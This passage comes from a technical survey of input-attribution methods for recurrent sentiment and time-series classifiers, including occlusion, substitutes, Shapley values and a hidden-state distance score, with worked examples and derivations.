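Li and colleagues conclude that the bidirectional LSTM is the most sensitive to sentiment words, followed by the LSTM and then the plain network. They suggest that gates help an LSTM focus on these words. The networks rank in the same order by accuracy, with 52.6% for the bidirectional LSTM, 50.1% for the LSTM and 45.3% for the plain network.

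The size of the differences is less reliable, because the formula divides by $-\log P(c\mid x)$, which is close to zero when the network is confident and correct. Erasing a word scores 68 if it lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.5, but 3.5 if it lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.1. A network that is more often confident will get much larger scores even if each word changes its probabilities by the same amount, and a few very confident examples can dominate an average. This may explain part of the gap for "masterpiece", which scores 104 in the bidirectional LSTM and 3.3 in the plain network.

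The negative scores are more useful in practice because they mark words whose removal makes the correct class more likely, and so point to the causes of errors. In the bidirectional LSTM, the most negative words include "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" and "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Li and colleagues also found errors in which a word described the plot, appeared in a hypothetical ("i should be enjoying this") or was outweighed by another part of the sentence ("flat, but with a revelatory performance"). But the formula can never give a score below −1, so a harmful word's score always looks small beside a helpful word's.

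### Comparing the final states of two runs

Removal scores do not have to use the class output. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, delete a word and measure how far the direction of the final state turns. For a sentence $S$ and the same sentence without word $i$, written $S_{\setminus i}$, their omission score is

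$$
\mathrm{omission}(i,S) = 1 - \cos\big(h_T(S),\, h_T(S_{\setminus i})\big).
$$

The score for "black" in "the black dog is running" comes from running the network on that sentence and on "the dog is running", then comparing the two final hidden states. The score is 0 if the states point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

This score is the distance between two hidden states from separate runs on different inputs. It therefore belongs with occlusion and omission rather than with distance scores, which compare successive states from a single run on the complete sequence.

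Kádár and colleagues computed omission scores for a network with two GRUs that share word vectors and process captions of photographs. The image pathway uses its final state to predict a vector representing the photograph, while the language pathway predicts the next word at every step. In the image pathway, nouns had the highest scores, followed by adjectives and then verbs, and function words had low scores. The language pathway had more even scores and was more sensitive than the image pathway to prepositions, determiners and particles.

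The researchers also removed the highest-scoring words from captions and used the image pathway's output to find the best-matching photograph. For one caption, the best match changed from a pizza on a plate to a table with salad-like dishes when they removed "pizza". Removing "baby" from another caption changed the match from a baby on a bed to a man on a bed. In these two cases, removing a word that greatly changed the final state also changed the output in the expected way. There is less reason to trust the language pathway's scores, because its final state comes after the end of the sentence, when there is no next word left to predict.

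For a classifier, the cosine score has two weaknesses. First, it has no sign and isn't tied to a class, so it also counts changes that don't affect the decision. In "slow but wonderful", the scores are 0.0003 for "slow", 0.09 for "but" and 0.96 for "wonderful". "But" scores far above "slow" mainly because deleting it sets the second component of the state to zero, and that component has no effect on the probability. Second, the cosine score ignores the state's length. If removing a word halved the final state without changing its direction, the score would be zero, even though the logit difference, ignoring any output bias, would also halve.

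### Inputs unlike the training data

Every removal score depends on the network's output for an altered sequence, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier labels positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, the usual zero replacement, lowers this to 0.890. But replacing the comma with "a" lowers it only to 0.977, so most of the drop comes from the padding token rather than the loss of the comma.

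Harbecke and Alt describe how this could distort an entire set of explanations, so that the scores measure grammar instead of sentiment. Suppose a classifier labels every ungrammatical sentence negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" positive, but removing almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical and flips the label, so almost every word looks important. In a negative review, removing a word leaves the label negative, so no word looks important.

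Their example is hypothetical, but Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) measured the same asymmetry in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. They trained convolutional networks on four collections of time series, ranked the readings by several attribution methods and replaced up to half of them. For one network trained on the FordB dataset, replacing readings had a clear effect when it predicted one class and almost none when it predicted the other, whichever replacement they used. They suspect that networks learn to associate certain values with certain classes. If a network associates zeros with class 0, for example, replacing important readings with zeros would only reinforce a prediction of class 0.

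The choice of replacement values can even reverse the result. Baer and colleagues used a measure that is positive when replacing the highest-ranked readings lowers the predicted probability more than replacing the lowest-ranked ones. On the Wafer dataset, the measure for one network's occlusion scores was 0.278 when they replaced readings with zeros and −0.204 when they used random noise. These networks are convolutional, and the experiments use replacement to test rankings, not to produce them. But the explanation doesn't depend on convolution, since a recurrent network can also learn that flat stretches belong to one class.

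The replacement may be distorting the scores if punctuation and other uninformative inputs score high, if scores are much smaller for predictions of one class than for the other, or if the ranking changes with the replacement. Running the network on a sequence made entirely of replacements is another useful check. The example network gives a probability of 0.5 for a sequence of zero vectors, which is ideal. If a network gives such a sequence a probability of 0.95 for one class, scores in favour of that class are probably too low.

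In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object to unfamiliar inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data, but the network's response to a token it never saw in training depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. They reject a common objection, that nobody can tell whether the prediction changed because information was missing or because the input looked strange. They argue that this question makes no sense for a single trained network, whose prediction changed because the analyst replaced a word.

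If a sentiment classifier is trained only on single words, replacing the word with a mask token always produces the same input, so every removal score depends on the network's output for that token. The training data does not determine that output, so equally accurate networks trained from different random seeds could produce different explanations. The scores describe how one particular network behaves, but an analyst can learn little from them about how that network uses words in real sentences.

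*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes perturbation as the dominant approach to explaining time-series classifiers, and its critical flaw as creating inputs unlike the model's training data. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends mask tokens for text and claims that they cancel a word's meaning without creating unfamiliar inputs. That is plausible only for a model trained with mask tokens, such as the one in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Recurrent classifiers are usually trained without them, so a mask token's vector is as arbitrary a replacement as any other.

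### Plausible substitutes

A language model can fill the gap with words that fit the context. Harbecke and Alt replace a word with many candidates and average the results:

$$
r(x_i) = f_c(x) - \sum_{\hat{x}_i} p_{\mathrm{LM}}(\hat{x}_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f_c(x_{\setminus i}, \hat{x}_i),
$$

where $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$, $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$ and $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the language model's probability for the substitute $\hat{x}_i$. They draw 100 substitutes for each word from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words.

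In their example, a classifier correctly labels "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Deleting "forced" or replacing it with an "unknown" token has little effect. But BERT suggests substitutes such as "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", and any of these lowers the probability of "negative" to below 0.001, so "forced" is then scored as important.

Kim and colleagues average over substitutes in the same way but measure the change in log-odds. The networks they tested included a bidirectional LSTM with attention. For words that human annotators had marked as neutral, the average score was 0.053 with substitutes and 0.175 with zeros. This suggests that substitutes reduce false alarms, although agreement with human annotators measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. They also replaced the highest-scoring words and measured how quickly the prediction changed, and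 substitutes did slightly better than zeros. But BERT supplied the replacement words in that test as well as the substitutes used for scoring, which favours the substitute method.

With substitutes, the score compares a word with others that could have been there, rather than with its absence. In a negative review containing "bit" and "disappointing", Kim and colleagues find that "bit" counts against the negative class, because likely alternatives such as "very" would have made the criticism stronger. That is informative, but if the context makes a word easy to guess, the language model will mostly produce the same word or a synonym, and the word's score will be close to zero even if the classifier depends on it. Harbecke and Alt also warn that the substitutes may be ungrammatical or make no sense for the task. Substitution also takes more computation, since BERT's vocabulary contains more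 than 30,000 tokens and each candidate needs its own run. Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a probability of $10^{-5}$ or less.

A result from Hase and colleagues seems to count against substitutes. They removed random tokens from the inputs of two Transformers (networks built on attention) in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy, assuming that a larger loss means a less familiar input. Averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 percentage points worse than the best method, and zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens. However, the assumption is doubtful for substitutes. If a language model puts "not" in front of "great", the sentence is natural but its correct label has changed, so a classifier that correctly changes its prediction is scored as wrong.

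Their remedy is to train the network on incomplete inputs as well. Each training batch also contains a copy of every example with only 5% to 50% of its tokens and the original label. This improved accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the kinds of replacement they tried, but it lowered accuracy on complete inputs by 0.7 points. The same training would work for an LSTM when zero vectors replace the removed tokens. Like pooling and input-cell attention, though, it doesn't help with a network already in use.

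Another approach is to change each word slightly instead of removing it. *Noiser* (2025) adds noise to word vectors that is too small to change the prediction, and scores each word by how robust the prediction is to that noise. The inputs stay closer to real ones, but the score, like a gradient, describes the model's behavior near the actual input rather than the effect of removing the word.

### Changes in timing

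Omission needs no replacement vector, and the shortened text is often natural, as in "the dog is running". But, as with "slow" in the example, it also gives the influence of every earlier word one less step to fade. The omission score of 0.23 for "but" comes entirely from this change in timing.

In an LSTM whose forget gates stay near 1, adding or removing one step makes little difference. In a time series, deleting readings can matter a great deal because it shortens the interval between two events, and the classifier may depend on that interval. The analyst can test whether timing matters by inserting a neutral vector into the original sequence and measuring how much the output changes. If the change is large, occlusion is safer than deletion, although it brings back the problem of choosing a replacement.

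### Words that overlap or work together

If a review calls a film both "wonderful" and "marvellous", either word may be enough for a confident prediction. Removing only one may then barely change the prediction, so both can get scores near zero. Removal can also count the same effect twice when words work together. In "not bad", removing either word can undo the effect of the whole phrase, so each word can get a score for the full effect.

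To detect such cases, the analyst can remove all the suspected words together and compare the effect with the sum of their separate scores. If the joint effect is much larger, the words are redundant with each other. If it is much smaller, much of their effect depends on their appearing together. In "slow but wonderful", the occlusion scores add up to 2.64, while replacing all three words lowers $s$ by 2.33, so the separate scores overcount slightly. In a long text the two kinds of error can cancel out, so agreement between the totals does not prove that the scores are right.

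Li and colleagues showed that a network can rely heavily on one input even when others carry overlapping information. They erased single components of the word vectors in simple feed-forward networks and found that, with one set of vectors, component 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, component 26 became dominant. With both removed, the networks used most of the other components and performed just as well. Component 31 therefore had a high removal score even though the networks could have learned to do without it. When the researchers used dropout, which disables random components during training, the two components lost much of their influence. A low score can mean that the network was able to use other inputs instead, while a high score shows only that this network relied on the input, not that the task required it.

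Windows help when related words are adjacent. A window of two removes "not bad" as a unit, and in a smooth time series a longer window removes a reading along with the neighbouring readings that the network could infer it from. Windows also make scores less precise. In "slow but wonderful", "but" gets an occlusion score of 1.32 with windows of two, only because one of its windows contains "wonderful". Windows still miss related words that are far apart.

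To handle distant words, Li and colleagues search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. Checking every combination is infeasible for long texts, so they train a second model to choose the words. Its reward is $1/|D|$ when removing a set $D$ of words changes the label, minus a penalty for breaking up phrases. They tested the method on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, with separate classifiers for the ratings of rooms, service, value and location. The sets chosen for a bidirectional LSTM were larger than those for a memory network, which uses attention, and sometimes included passages about the wrong aspect. They take this as evidence that the memory network is easier to interpret. But the LSTM was a poor classifier, with 29.8% accuracy for rooms compared with about 20% for guessing among the five ratings, so its sets may accurately show which words it used. The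 method also rewards any change of label, including one caused by the remaining text being ungrammatical.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with both problems by averaging over all the contexts in which a word could appear. If $v(A)$ is the output when only the words in the set $A$ are present, the score of word $i$ among $n$ words is

$$
\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(A\cup\{i\}) - v(A)\big].
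$$

The scores add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output with every word removed. For "slow but wonderful", with removed words replaced by zeros, the scores are −0.32, 0 and 2.66, which add up to 2.33.

This solves the problem of total credit, but the analyst can no longer tell two words that are each sufficient from two words that only work together, because each word gets half the credit in both cases. The number of sets doubles with every word and passes a million at 20 words, so long texts require sampling. The sets also leave out half the text on average, which makes the inputs far stranger than those of ordinary occlusion. Harbecke and Alt note that a language model could fill these gaps with substitutes, but that its errors may grow as more words go missing.

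Poerner and colleagues sample differently, preserving word order. Their method, LIMSSE, draws 3,000 passages of one to six consecutive words from the text, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the words present. The linear model's weights are the scores. Most of the passages read like language because their words are consecutive, but a network trained on whole documents may respond differently to such short inputs, and no passage can contain two related words that are more than five positions apart.

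For time series, *CoLaX* (2026) reduces the number of sets by computing Shapley values for segments instead of single readings. It replaces a missing segment with a straight line between the readings on either side, which avoids the artificial jumps that zeros would create at its edges. This works well for a spike, which the line removes completely. But a steady rise is already close to a straight line, so replacing it changes little and the segment will get a low score even if the classifier relies on the trend. The final map also uses absolute values, so it does not show which segments counted against the prediction.

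## Scoring inputs by distance to the final hidden state

Gradient scores need a backward pass, and removal scores need an extra run for every word. The distance score needs only the hidden states that the network already computes to make its prediction. 苏剑林 (2017) proposed it for sentiment classifiers in a blog post, *Evaluation of Input Importance in RNN Models*. He reasons that the classifier decides from the final state $h_T$, so $h_T$ can serve as a target that the earlier states gradually approach. Processing word $t$ moves the network from $h_{t-1}$ to $h_t$. The word gets a positive score if this step brings the state closer to the target and a negative score if it takes the state further away.

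Let $D_t = \|h_T - h_t\|$ be the distance that remains after step $t$. The distance score is

$$
d_t = \frac{D_{t-1} - D_t}{\|h_T\|}.
$$

Dividing by $\|h_T\|$ is optional. It doesn't change the ranking within a review, but it makes scores easier to compare between reviews whose final states differ in norm.

### From states to scores

1. Run the network once and keep every hidden state, including the starting state $h_0$.
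2. Compute the distance from each state to $h_T$. The last distance is zero.
3. Subtract each distance from the one before it.
4. Divide the results by $\|h_T\|$.

For "slow but wonderful", this gives:

| | Start | slow | but | wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the final state | 0.86 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Distance score | | −0.73 | 0.37 | 1.36 |

"But" recovers about half of the distance lost at "slow", and "wonderful" covers the rest.

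Computing the distances adds very little computation. With $n$ components in the hidden state, each distance takes about $n$ multiplications, while the network's own update multiplies the state by a matrix with $n^2$ entries. The analyst needs access to the hidden states, whereas occlusion requires only the outputs.

### What the arithmetic guarantees

When the scores are added up, every distance except the first and last cancels:

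$$
\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t = \frac{D_0 - D_T}{\|h_T\|} = \frac{\|h_T - h_0\|}{\|h_T\|}.
$$

The total is therefore 1 whenever the network starts from a zero state, which is the usual choice. *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (2017) starts both the hidden state and the cell state at zero. The 14 scores that 苏剑林 prints for his sentence "Very bad, nothing is worse than this, it really is too bad" add up to 1.000, as expected.

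Distance scores add up to 1 whether the prediction is confident or undecided. This total means less than the completeness of integrated gradients, where the scores add up to a change in the class output and their sum therefore depends on the prediction. A distance score of 0.3 is a share of the distance between two states and doesn't mean that the word supplied 30% of the evidence. It isn't always a share in the ordinary sense either, because negative scores allow others to exceed 1, as the score for "wonderful" does.

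The same cancellation works within a phrase. The scores of the phrase's words add up to the distance before its first word minus the distance after its last, so an analyst can score the phrase exactly without running the model again.

No score can exceed the length of the state increment divided by $\|h_T\|$. By the triangle inequality, going from $h_{t-1}$ to $h_T$ directly is never longer than going through $h_t$, so $D_{t-1} \le \|h_t - h_{t-1}\| + D_t$. Swapping the two states gives the same limit in the other direction, and together they give

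$$
|d_t| \le \frac{\|h_t - h_{t-1}\|}{\|h_T\|}.
$$

A step reaches the upper limit only if it moves straight toward the final state without passing it. In the example, the word "but" moves the state by 0.84 and reduces the distance by only 0.32, because much of the movement is sideways.

A second limit is that $d_t \le D_{t-1}/\|h_T\|$, because distances can't be negative. Once the state is close to its final position, no later word can get a large positive score unless another word first moves the state away.

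The last word's score can never be negative. Since $D_T = 0$, the score is always $\|h_T - h_{T-1}\|/\|h_T\|$, the largest value that the first limit allows, whichever direction the hidden state moves. In all nine reviews that 苏剑林 scores, the last item has a positive score, and in six of them that item is a punctuation mark.

In a state space with many dimensions, this advantage extends to the last few words. Suppose each of 100 words moves the state by the same length, at right angles to all the other movements. The remaining distance to $h_T$ after step $t$ is then proportional to $\sqrt{100-t}$. The last word scores 0.100, the one before it 0.041 and the first 0.005, although all the words moved the state equally far and every movement remains part of $h_T$.

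### Do the states approach the final one?

The premise has to mean more than that the hidden states end at the final state, since that is true of every sequence. It would hold best if the network moved its state along a line, in one direction for evidence of one class and in the opposite direction for evidence of the other.

Trained sentiment classifiers come fairly close to this. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) studied four kinds of recurrent network, including plain networks, LSTMs and GRUs, on three collections of reviews. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the hidden states. The researchers found about 500 fixed points, states that hardly change when the input is zero, roughly along a line that pointed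 in the same direction as the output weights. Positive words pushed the state towards one end of this line and negative words towards the other, while neutral words had little effect. Movement along the line persisted for about 1,000 words, compared with an average review length of about 175 words. Movement in most other directions faded quickly.

If $a_t$ is the state's position on such a line, the distance score before division is

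$$
|a_T - a_{t-1}| - |a_T - a_t|.
$$

As long as the state stays on one side of $a_T$, this is the full movement towards the final position and is proportional to the change in the logit. In this ideal network, the distance score would measure evidence with almost no extra computation.

The score would still have the wrong sign when the hidden state overshoots its final position. Suppose a review is full of praise but ends with a complaint, so the final state is positive but less so than an earlier one. Any praise that pushed the state past its final position gets a negative score, and the complaint gets a positive score for bringing the state back, even though the praise is evidence for the positive class and the complaint is evidence against it.

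*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the resting states of a classifier with $N$ classes as a simplex with $N-1$ dimensions, which is a triangle for three classes. With more than two classes, a word can move the state towards its final position by ruling out any of several rival classes, but its distance score is a single number that doesn't show which.

### Nine scored reviews

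苏剑林 tested the score on a Chinese sentiment classifier with about 90% validation accuracy. He adapted the classifier from the code in an earlier post, *Text Sentiment Classification (3)* (2016). The word-based version in that post has 256-dimensional embeddings, an LSTM with 128 hidden units and a single output. Its training data came from a collection of more than 20,000 labelled sentences in six domains, which 苏剑林 (2015), in *Text Sentiment Classification (II)*, had assembled from various sources.

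Many of the results look sensible. "Messy" scores 0.487 in one complaint, "black-hearted" scores 0.428 in another, and "very fast" ranks first, at 0.272, in a favourable review of a water heater. 苏剑林 considers the method clearly effective because the highest-ranked words generally express strong feeling.

That is evidence of plausibility, but the lists also contain many results that are harder to explain. The top word in an unfavourable book review is "book", at 0.215, just ahead of "mediocre". In a review that says a product works well and seems authentic, the top word is "mall". Two full stops together account for 0.409 of the total in the review containing "messy".

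Some high scores only reverse the previous step. In the water-heater review, "quite fast" ranks second with 0.243, but the word just before it, "heating", has −0.255, so the phrase "heating quite fast" gets −0.012. "Heating" moved the state away from its final position, and "quite fast" brought it back to almost its earlier distance. Adding up the scores over short phrases helps avoid misreading any one of them, since a ranking of single words doesn't show these reversals.

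In the yoghurt review, a phrase of clear praise scores below zero. The reviewer calls the taste "super great", but "taste" scores −0.088, "super" 0.050 and "great" −0.107, so the phrase moved the state away from its final position by 0.146. In the rest of the review, the reviewer says that the price is a little high, and "expensive" scores 0.046. The praise may have made the state more positive than it was at the end, with the remark about price bringing it back, or the movement may have had nothing to do with sentiment. Recording the logit after every word would distinguish the two explanations, but 苏剑林 prints only the scores.

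### Why repeated words fade

In the "very bad" sentence, the word "bad" occurs three times and scores 0.359, 0.200 and −0.051. In another example, "happy" scores 0.275, 0.206 and 0.093. 苏剑林 explains that the network can already complete the classification from the earlier occurrences, so later ones matter less.

The printed scores make it possible to check how far the state had come. Since the final distance is zero, the distance before any word is the sum of its own score and all later scores. For the "very bad" sentence this gives:

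| Word | Distance score | Distance left, as a multiple of $\lVert h_T\rVert$ |
|---|---|---|
| very | −0.128 | 1.128 |
| **bad** | 0.359 | 0.770 |
| comma | −0.014 | 0.783 |
| nothing | 0.201 | 0.582 |
| than | 0.087 | 0.495 |
| this | 0.034 | 0.462 |
| even more | 0.087 | 0.374 |
| **bad** | 0.200 | 0.174 |
| particle | −0.021 | 0.195 |
| particle | −0.041 | 0.236 |
| comma | −0.056 | 0.292 |
| really too | 0.189 | 0.103 |
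| **bad** | −0.051 | 0.154 |
| particle | 0.154 | 0.000 |

Before the third "bad", the state was already close to its final position, with only 0.103 of the distance left, so this word could not have scored more than 0.103. This partly supports 苏剑林's explanation. But the final particle then moved the state by 0.154, three times the size of the third "bad"'s score, and few readers would say that the particle did more to make the review negative.

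Scores for a repeated word fade only if each occurrence moves the state less than the one before. In a network that adds up evidence along a line and never forgets, three identical words would move the state by equal amounts and get equal scores. The movements can shrink because the network is reaching a limit, as 苏剑林 suggests, or because it forgets part of its old state at every step. In the second case, the last occurrence contributes most to the final state because the network has had the least time to forget it, yet the first occurrence gets the highest distance score.

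Removing words would give different scores, because redundant words can all score near zero. The distance score gives most of the credit to the first occurrence, which is some evidence of when the network's classification was settled but little evidence of which occurrence it depended on.

### Exclamation marks and exact zeros

One complaint contains six exclamation marks, with scores of 0.115, 0.100, 0.086, 0.075, 0.065 and 0.056. Together they make up half the total score. Each score is about 0.87 times the one before, as we would expect if each repeat of an input moved the state straight towards a fixed point, covering 13% of the remaining distance.

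If so, the state had not settled when the review ended. By the same pattern, a long run of further exclamation marks would have moved it by more than another third of its final length. That would also have changed the final state used for scoring, and so the score of every earlier word, including the 0.428 for "black-hearted". The distance scores of the exclamation marks in the review would be the same whether they made the classifier more confident that the review was negative or moved the state in a direction that the output layer ignores.

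Eight words in the nine reviews score exactly zero, including "annoying", "rude" and "bad review". An LSTM almost never leaves all 128 components of its state unchanged when it processes an ordinary word. Even "on the market", in the book review, scores 0.00006. The network therefore probably skipped these eight words. This inference rests on the scores and on the earlier code, which discards words that occur fewer than five times and reserves index 0 for padding. If the later version also gave rare words index 0 and masked it, the LSTM would have carried its state past them unchanged. TensorFlow's *Keras 中的遮盖和填充*, a guide to masking and padding, confirms that an LSTM layer ignores masked steps.

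The scores of the exclamation marks support this inference. The ratio between the first two scores is 0.87, the same as between the others, even though "Bad review" comes between those two marks. If the LSTM had processed a word there, the ratio would probably have been different.

A zero for a skipped word is faithful, even if it looks odd. The network did not process "bad review", and the fault would lie in its vocabulary. Exact zeros are a reason to check how the software treats rare words before blaming the attribution method.

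苏剑林 offers these examples but no controlled test. He did not remove the high-scoring words to see whether the prediction changed, compare the ranking with gradients, or repeat the procedure on an untrained network. There seems to be no later published test or use of the score. The only support for it is therefore the geometry of trained networks and nine lists of words. This is enough to justify using the score for a quick look at a classifier, but not to support a claim about why the classifier made a decision.

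### Where the score misleads

Scores are measured against the final hidden state the network reached, so a word with a positive score promotes correct classification, as 苏剑林 describes it, only if the classifier is right. If the network misclassifies a favourable review as negative, the words that caused the error will tend to get positive scores. This is useful for debugging as long as the analyst doesn't take a positive score as a sign that the network used the word correctly.

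The analyst also cannot choose which class to explain, because the distance formula gives the same scores whether the question is why the review was labelled positive or why it was not labelled neutral.

The formula also leaves out the output weights. The output layer of the 128-unit LSTM reduces the state to one number, so only movement along one direction changes the logit. Movement in the 127 perpendicular directions has no immediate effect on it, but the distance score counts all 128 equally. This is why "but" scores 0.37 in the example, and the cosine omission score has the same fault. The results of Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that this often does little harm in trained sentiment classifiers, because most of the movement there is along the output direction. Weighting each state increment by the class's output weights corrects the problem.

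The word at which the state moves may also not be the word that caused the outcome. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found that words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state of a GRU trained on Yelp reviews off the line for 5 to 10 steps. During that time the network responds differently to other words. After "not", for example, positive words count as less positive and negative words as less negative.

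In "not bad", the word "not" can determine the outcome without moving the hidden state in the positive direction. "Bad" then moves the state in that direction and gets the credit, and the distance score cannot assign any of it to "not". How often this matters depends on the task. Shuffling the words of the Yelp reviews, which breaks up such phrases, lowered the GRU's accuracy by only about 4%, so most of its decisions did not depend on word order. But people are most likely to ask for an explanation of the reviews where negation decides the label.

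"Not" can still score high by itself. In one of the complaints 苏剑林 analyzes, it has the highest score, 0.244, while the word after it, "support", scores −0.127. This suggests that his LSTM treated "not" partly as a negative word and "support" partly as a positive one, although the phrase means that a phone function was unavailable.

*Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) also uses the change in the hidden state to measure an input's influence, but uses a word's expected effect on each unit as a more stable measure than a single change. An average can't explain one prediction, but it can help detect misplaced credit. If "bad" usually moves the state one way but moves it the other way in a particular review, an earlier word has probably changed how the network processes "bad".

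The score also does not account for what happens to a movement afterwards. Du and colleagues point out that writing the final state as a sum of state increments assumes that all the evidence gathered by one step passes to the next. Distance scores make the same assumption about earlier movements. Even if the network later forgets an early word completely, the word keeps its score for moving the state, and the steps where the forgetting happens are also scored for the movement it causes.

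Finally, the score compares every step with the final hidden state, which the last steps help to determine. A simple check is to add a full stop or another neutral token to the end of the review and recompute the prediction and the scores. If the prediction stays the same but the ranking changes, the ranking depends on the particular hidden state in which the review happened to end.

### Adapting the score to other networks

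The GRU keeps all its memory in the hidden state, so the formula applies unchanged. An LSTM also has a cell state, and since $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, a change in the output gate $o_t$ can change the hidden state even if the cell state stays the same. The LSTM could store the effect of "terrible" in its cell state while the output gate is closed. If the gate then opened at a comma ten words later, the comma would get the score.

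Measuring distances between cell states avoids this but creates another problem. Cell components have no fixed upper limit, so a unit that counts words could grow large enough to dominate the distance, even though tanh flattens almost everything above 3. A compromise is to apply the final output gate to every cell state:

$$
\tilde h_t = o_T \odot \tanh(c_t),
$$

and to measure the distance from each $\tilde h_t$ to $h_T$. This counts stored content when it enters the cell, and only to the extent that the gate releases it at the end. Since $\tilde h_T = h_T$ and a zero cell state gives $\tilde h_0 = 0$, the scores still add up to 1. The variant follows from the LSTM's equations, and like the original it lacks a controlled test.

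Padding can change the total of the word scores in any network. The 2016 code pads the end of each text to reach 100 words and does not mask the padding. A 14-word review would then go through 86 padding steps before its final state, and the scores of the real words would not generally add up to 1. The analyst can mask the padding or run the review without it. If padding comes before the text, the state is no longer zero at the first word, so the word scores may again not add up to 1.

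*LSTMVis* (2016), a tool for viewing hidden states, notes that stacked layers produce several state vectors at each step. The top layer is the natural choice because the classifier uses its state. But a lower layer may hold information for some time before the top layer responds to it, so the score can appear late, as with a closed output gate.

In a bidirectional network, the forward pass ends at the last word and the backward pass at the first. Each pass needs its own target:

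$$
\overrightarrow{d}_t = \frac{\|\overrightarrow{h}_T - \overrightarrow{h}_{t-1}\| - \|\overrightarrow{h}_T - \overrightarrow{h}_t\|}{\|\overrightarrow{h}_T\|},
\qquad
\overleftarrow{d}_t = \frac{\|\overleftarrow{h}_1 - \overleftarrow{h}_{t+1}\| - \|\overleftarrow{h}_1 - \overleftarrow{h}_t\|}{\|\overleftarrow{h}_1\|}.
$$

With zero starting states, each set of scores adds up to 1. Averaging the two sets gives one score per word but assumes that both passes matter equally to the decision, so it is safer to report them side by side. It also matters which states the classifier uses. The D2L textbook chapter *情感分析* classifies film reviews with a multilayer bidirectional network and joins the top layer's outputs at the first and last positions. These outputs include a forward state that has processed only the first word and a backward state that has processed only the last, so these two words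 also affect the classifier directly, and the scores above omit this effect.

A classifier that averages all its hidden states has a different target, the average itself. The analyst can build it up one state at a time,

$$
p_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{t} h_k ,
$$

and score each step by how much closer it brings $p_t$ to $p_T$. The scores add up to 1 after division by $\|p_T\|$, but their meaning changes. Each step now adds the whole state $h_t/T$ instead of the change in the state. If the network remembers "wonderful" for the next 50 words, all 50 of those steps move $p_t$ in the direction of "wonderful" and share its credit. The result describes positions in the text and says little about individual words.

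With max-pooling, the running maximum of each component takes the place of the hidden state. It never falls, so its distance to the final maximum never increases and no word can get a negative score. The analyst has to choose a starting vector, and −1 in every component is reasonable because hidden states cannot go lower. For the scores to add up to 1, the analyst should divide them by the distance from the starting vector to the final maximum.

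## How the scores are related: three small networks worked by hand

Any score based on hidden states starts from the state increment, $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. Applying the output layer to $h_{t-1}$ and to $h_t$ gives two logits for class $c$ that differ by exactly $w_c\cdot\Delta_t$, where $w_c$ contains the output weights for that class.

The distance score compares the same increment with the direction from the current state to the final one. Let $u_t$ be the vector of length 1 that points from $h_{t-1}$ to $h_T$, and let $\Delta_t^{\perp}$ be the part of the increment at right angles to it. For a small step,

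$$
\|h_T-h_{t-1}\|-\|h_T-h_t\| \;\approx\; u_t\cdot\Delta_t-\frac{\|\Delta_t^{\perp}\|^2}{2\,\|h_T-h_{t-1}\|}.
$$

The last term shrinks with the square of the step, so for very small steps only $u_t\cdot\Delta_t$ remains. This approximation requires the step to be small compared with the remaining distance, so it tends to get worse near the end of the sequence. Sideways movement can only lower the score, so $u_t\cdot\Delta_t$ is an upper limit for steps of any size.

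The class weights $w_c$ are the same for every review and step, whereas $u_t$ changes from step to step and depends on where the review ended. For small steps, the two scores are proportional if $u_t$ always points along $w_c$, but otherwise they can rank the words differently.

A distance score can therefore mislead because it ignores forgetting or because it uses the wrong direction. Network 1 below isolates forgetting, and Network 3 isolates direction. In Network 2 the state has an upper limit, and even occlusion and integrated gradients disagree.

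### When gradient and removal scores are equal

Gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients all multiply an input by a gradient, but they take the gradient in different places. Gradient times input takes it at the actual input. Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion with a zero baseline uses the average gradient as one input rises from zero to its actual value while the others stay fixed:

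$$
s(x)-s(x_{t\to 0}) = x_t\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t}\, s(x_{t\to\alpha x_t})\,d\alpha .
$$

Here $x_{t\to\alpha x_t}$ is the sequence with input $t$ scaled by $\alpha$. Integrated gradients use the average as all the inputs rise together.

In a linear network the gradient is the same everywhere, so the three scores must be equal. Take $h_t = W_{hh}h_{t-1}+W_{hx}x_t$, with a zero starting state and $s = w\cdot h_T$. Substituting each state into the next gives

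$$
s=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w^\top W_{hh}^{\,T-t}\,W_{hx}\,x_t .
$$

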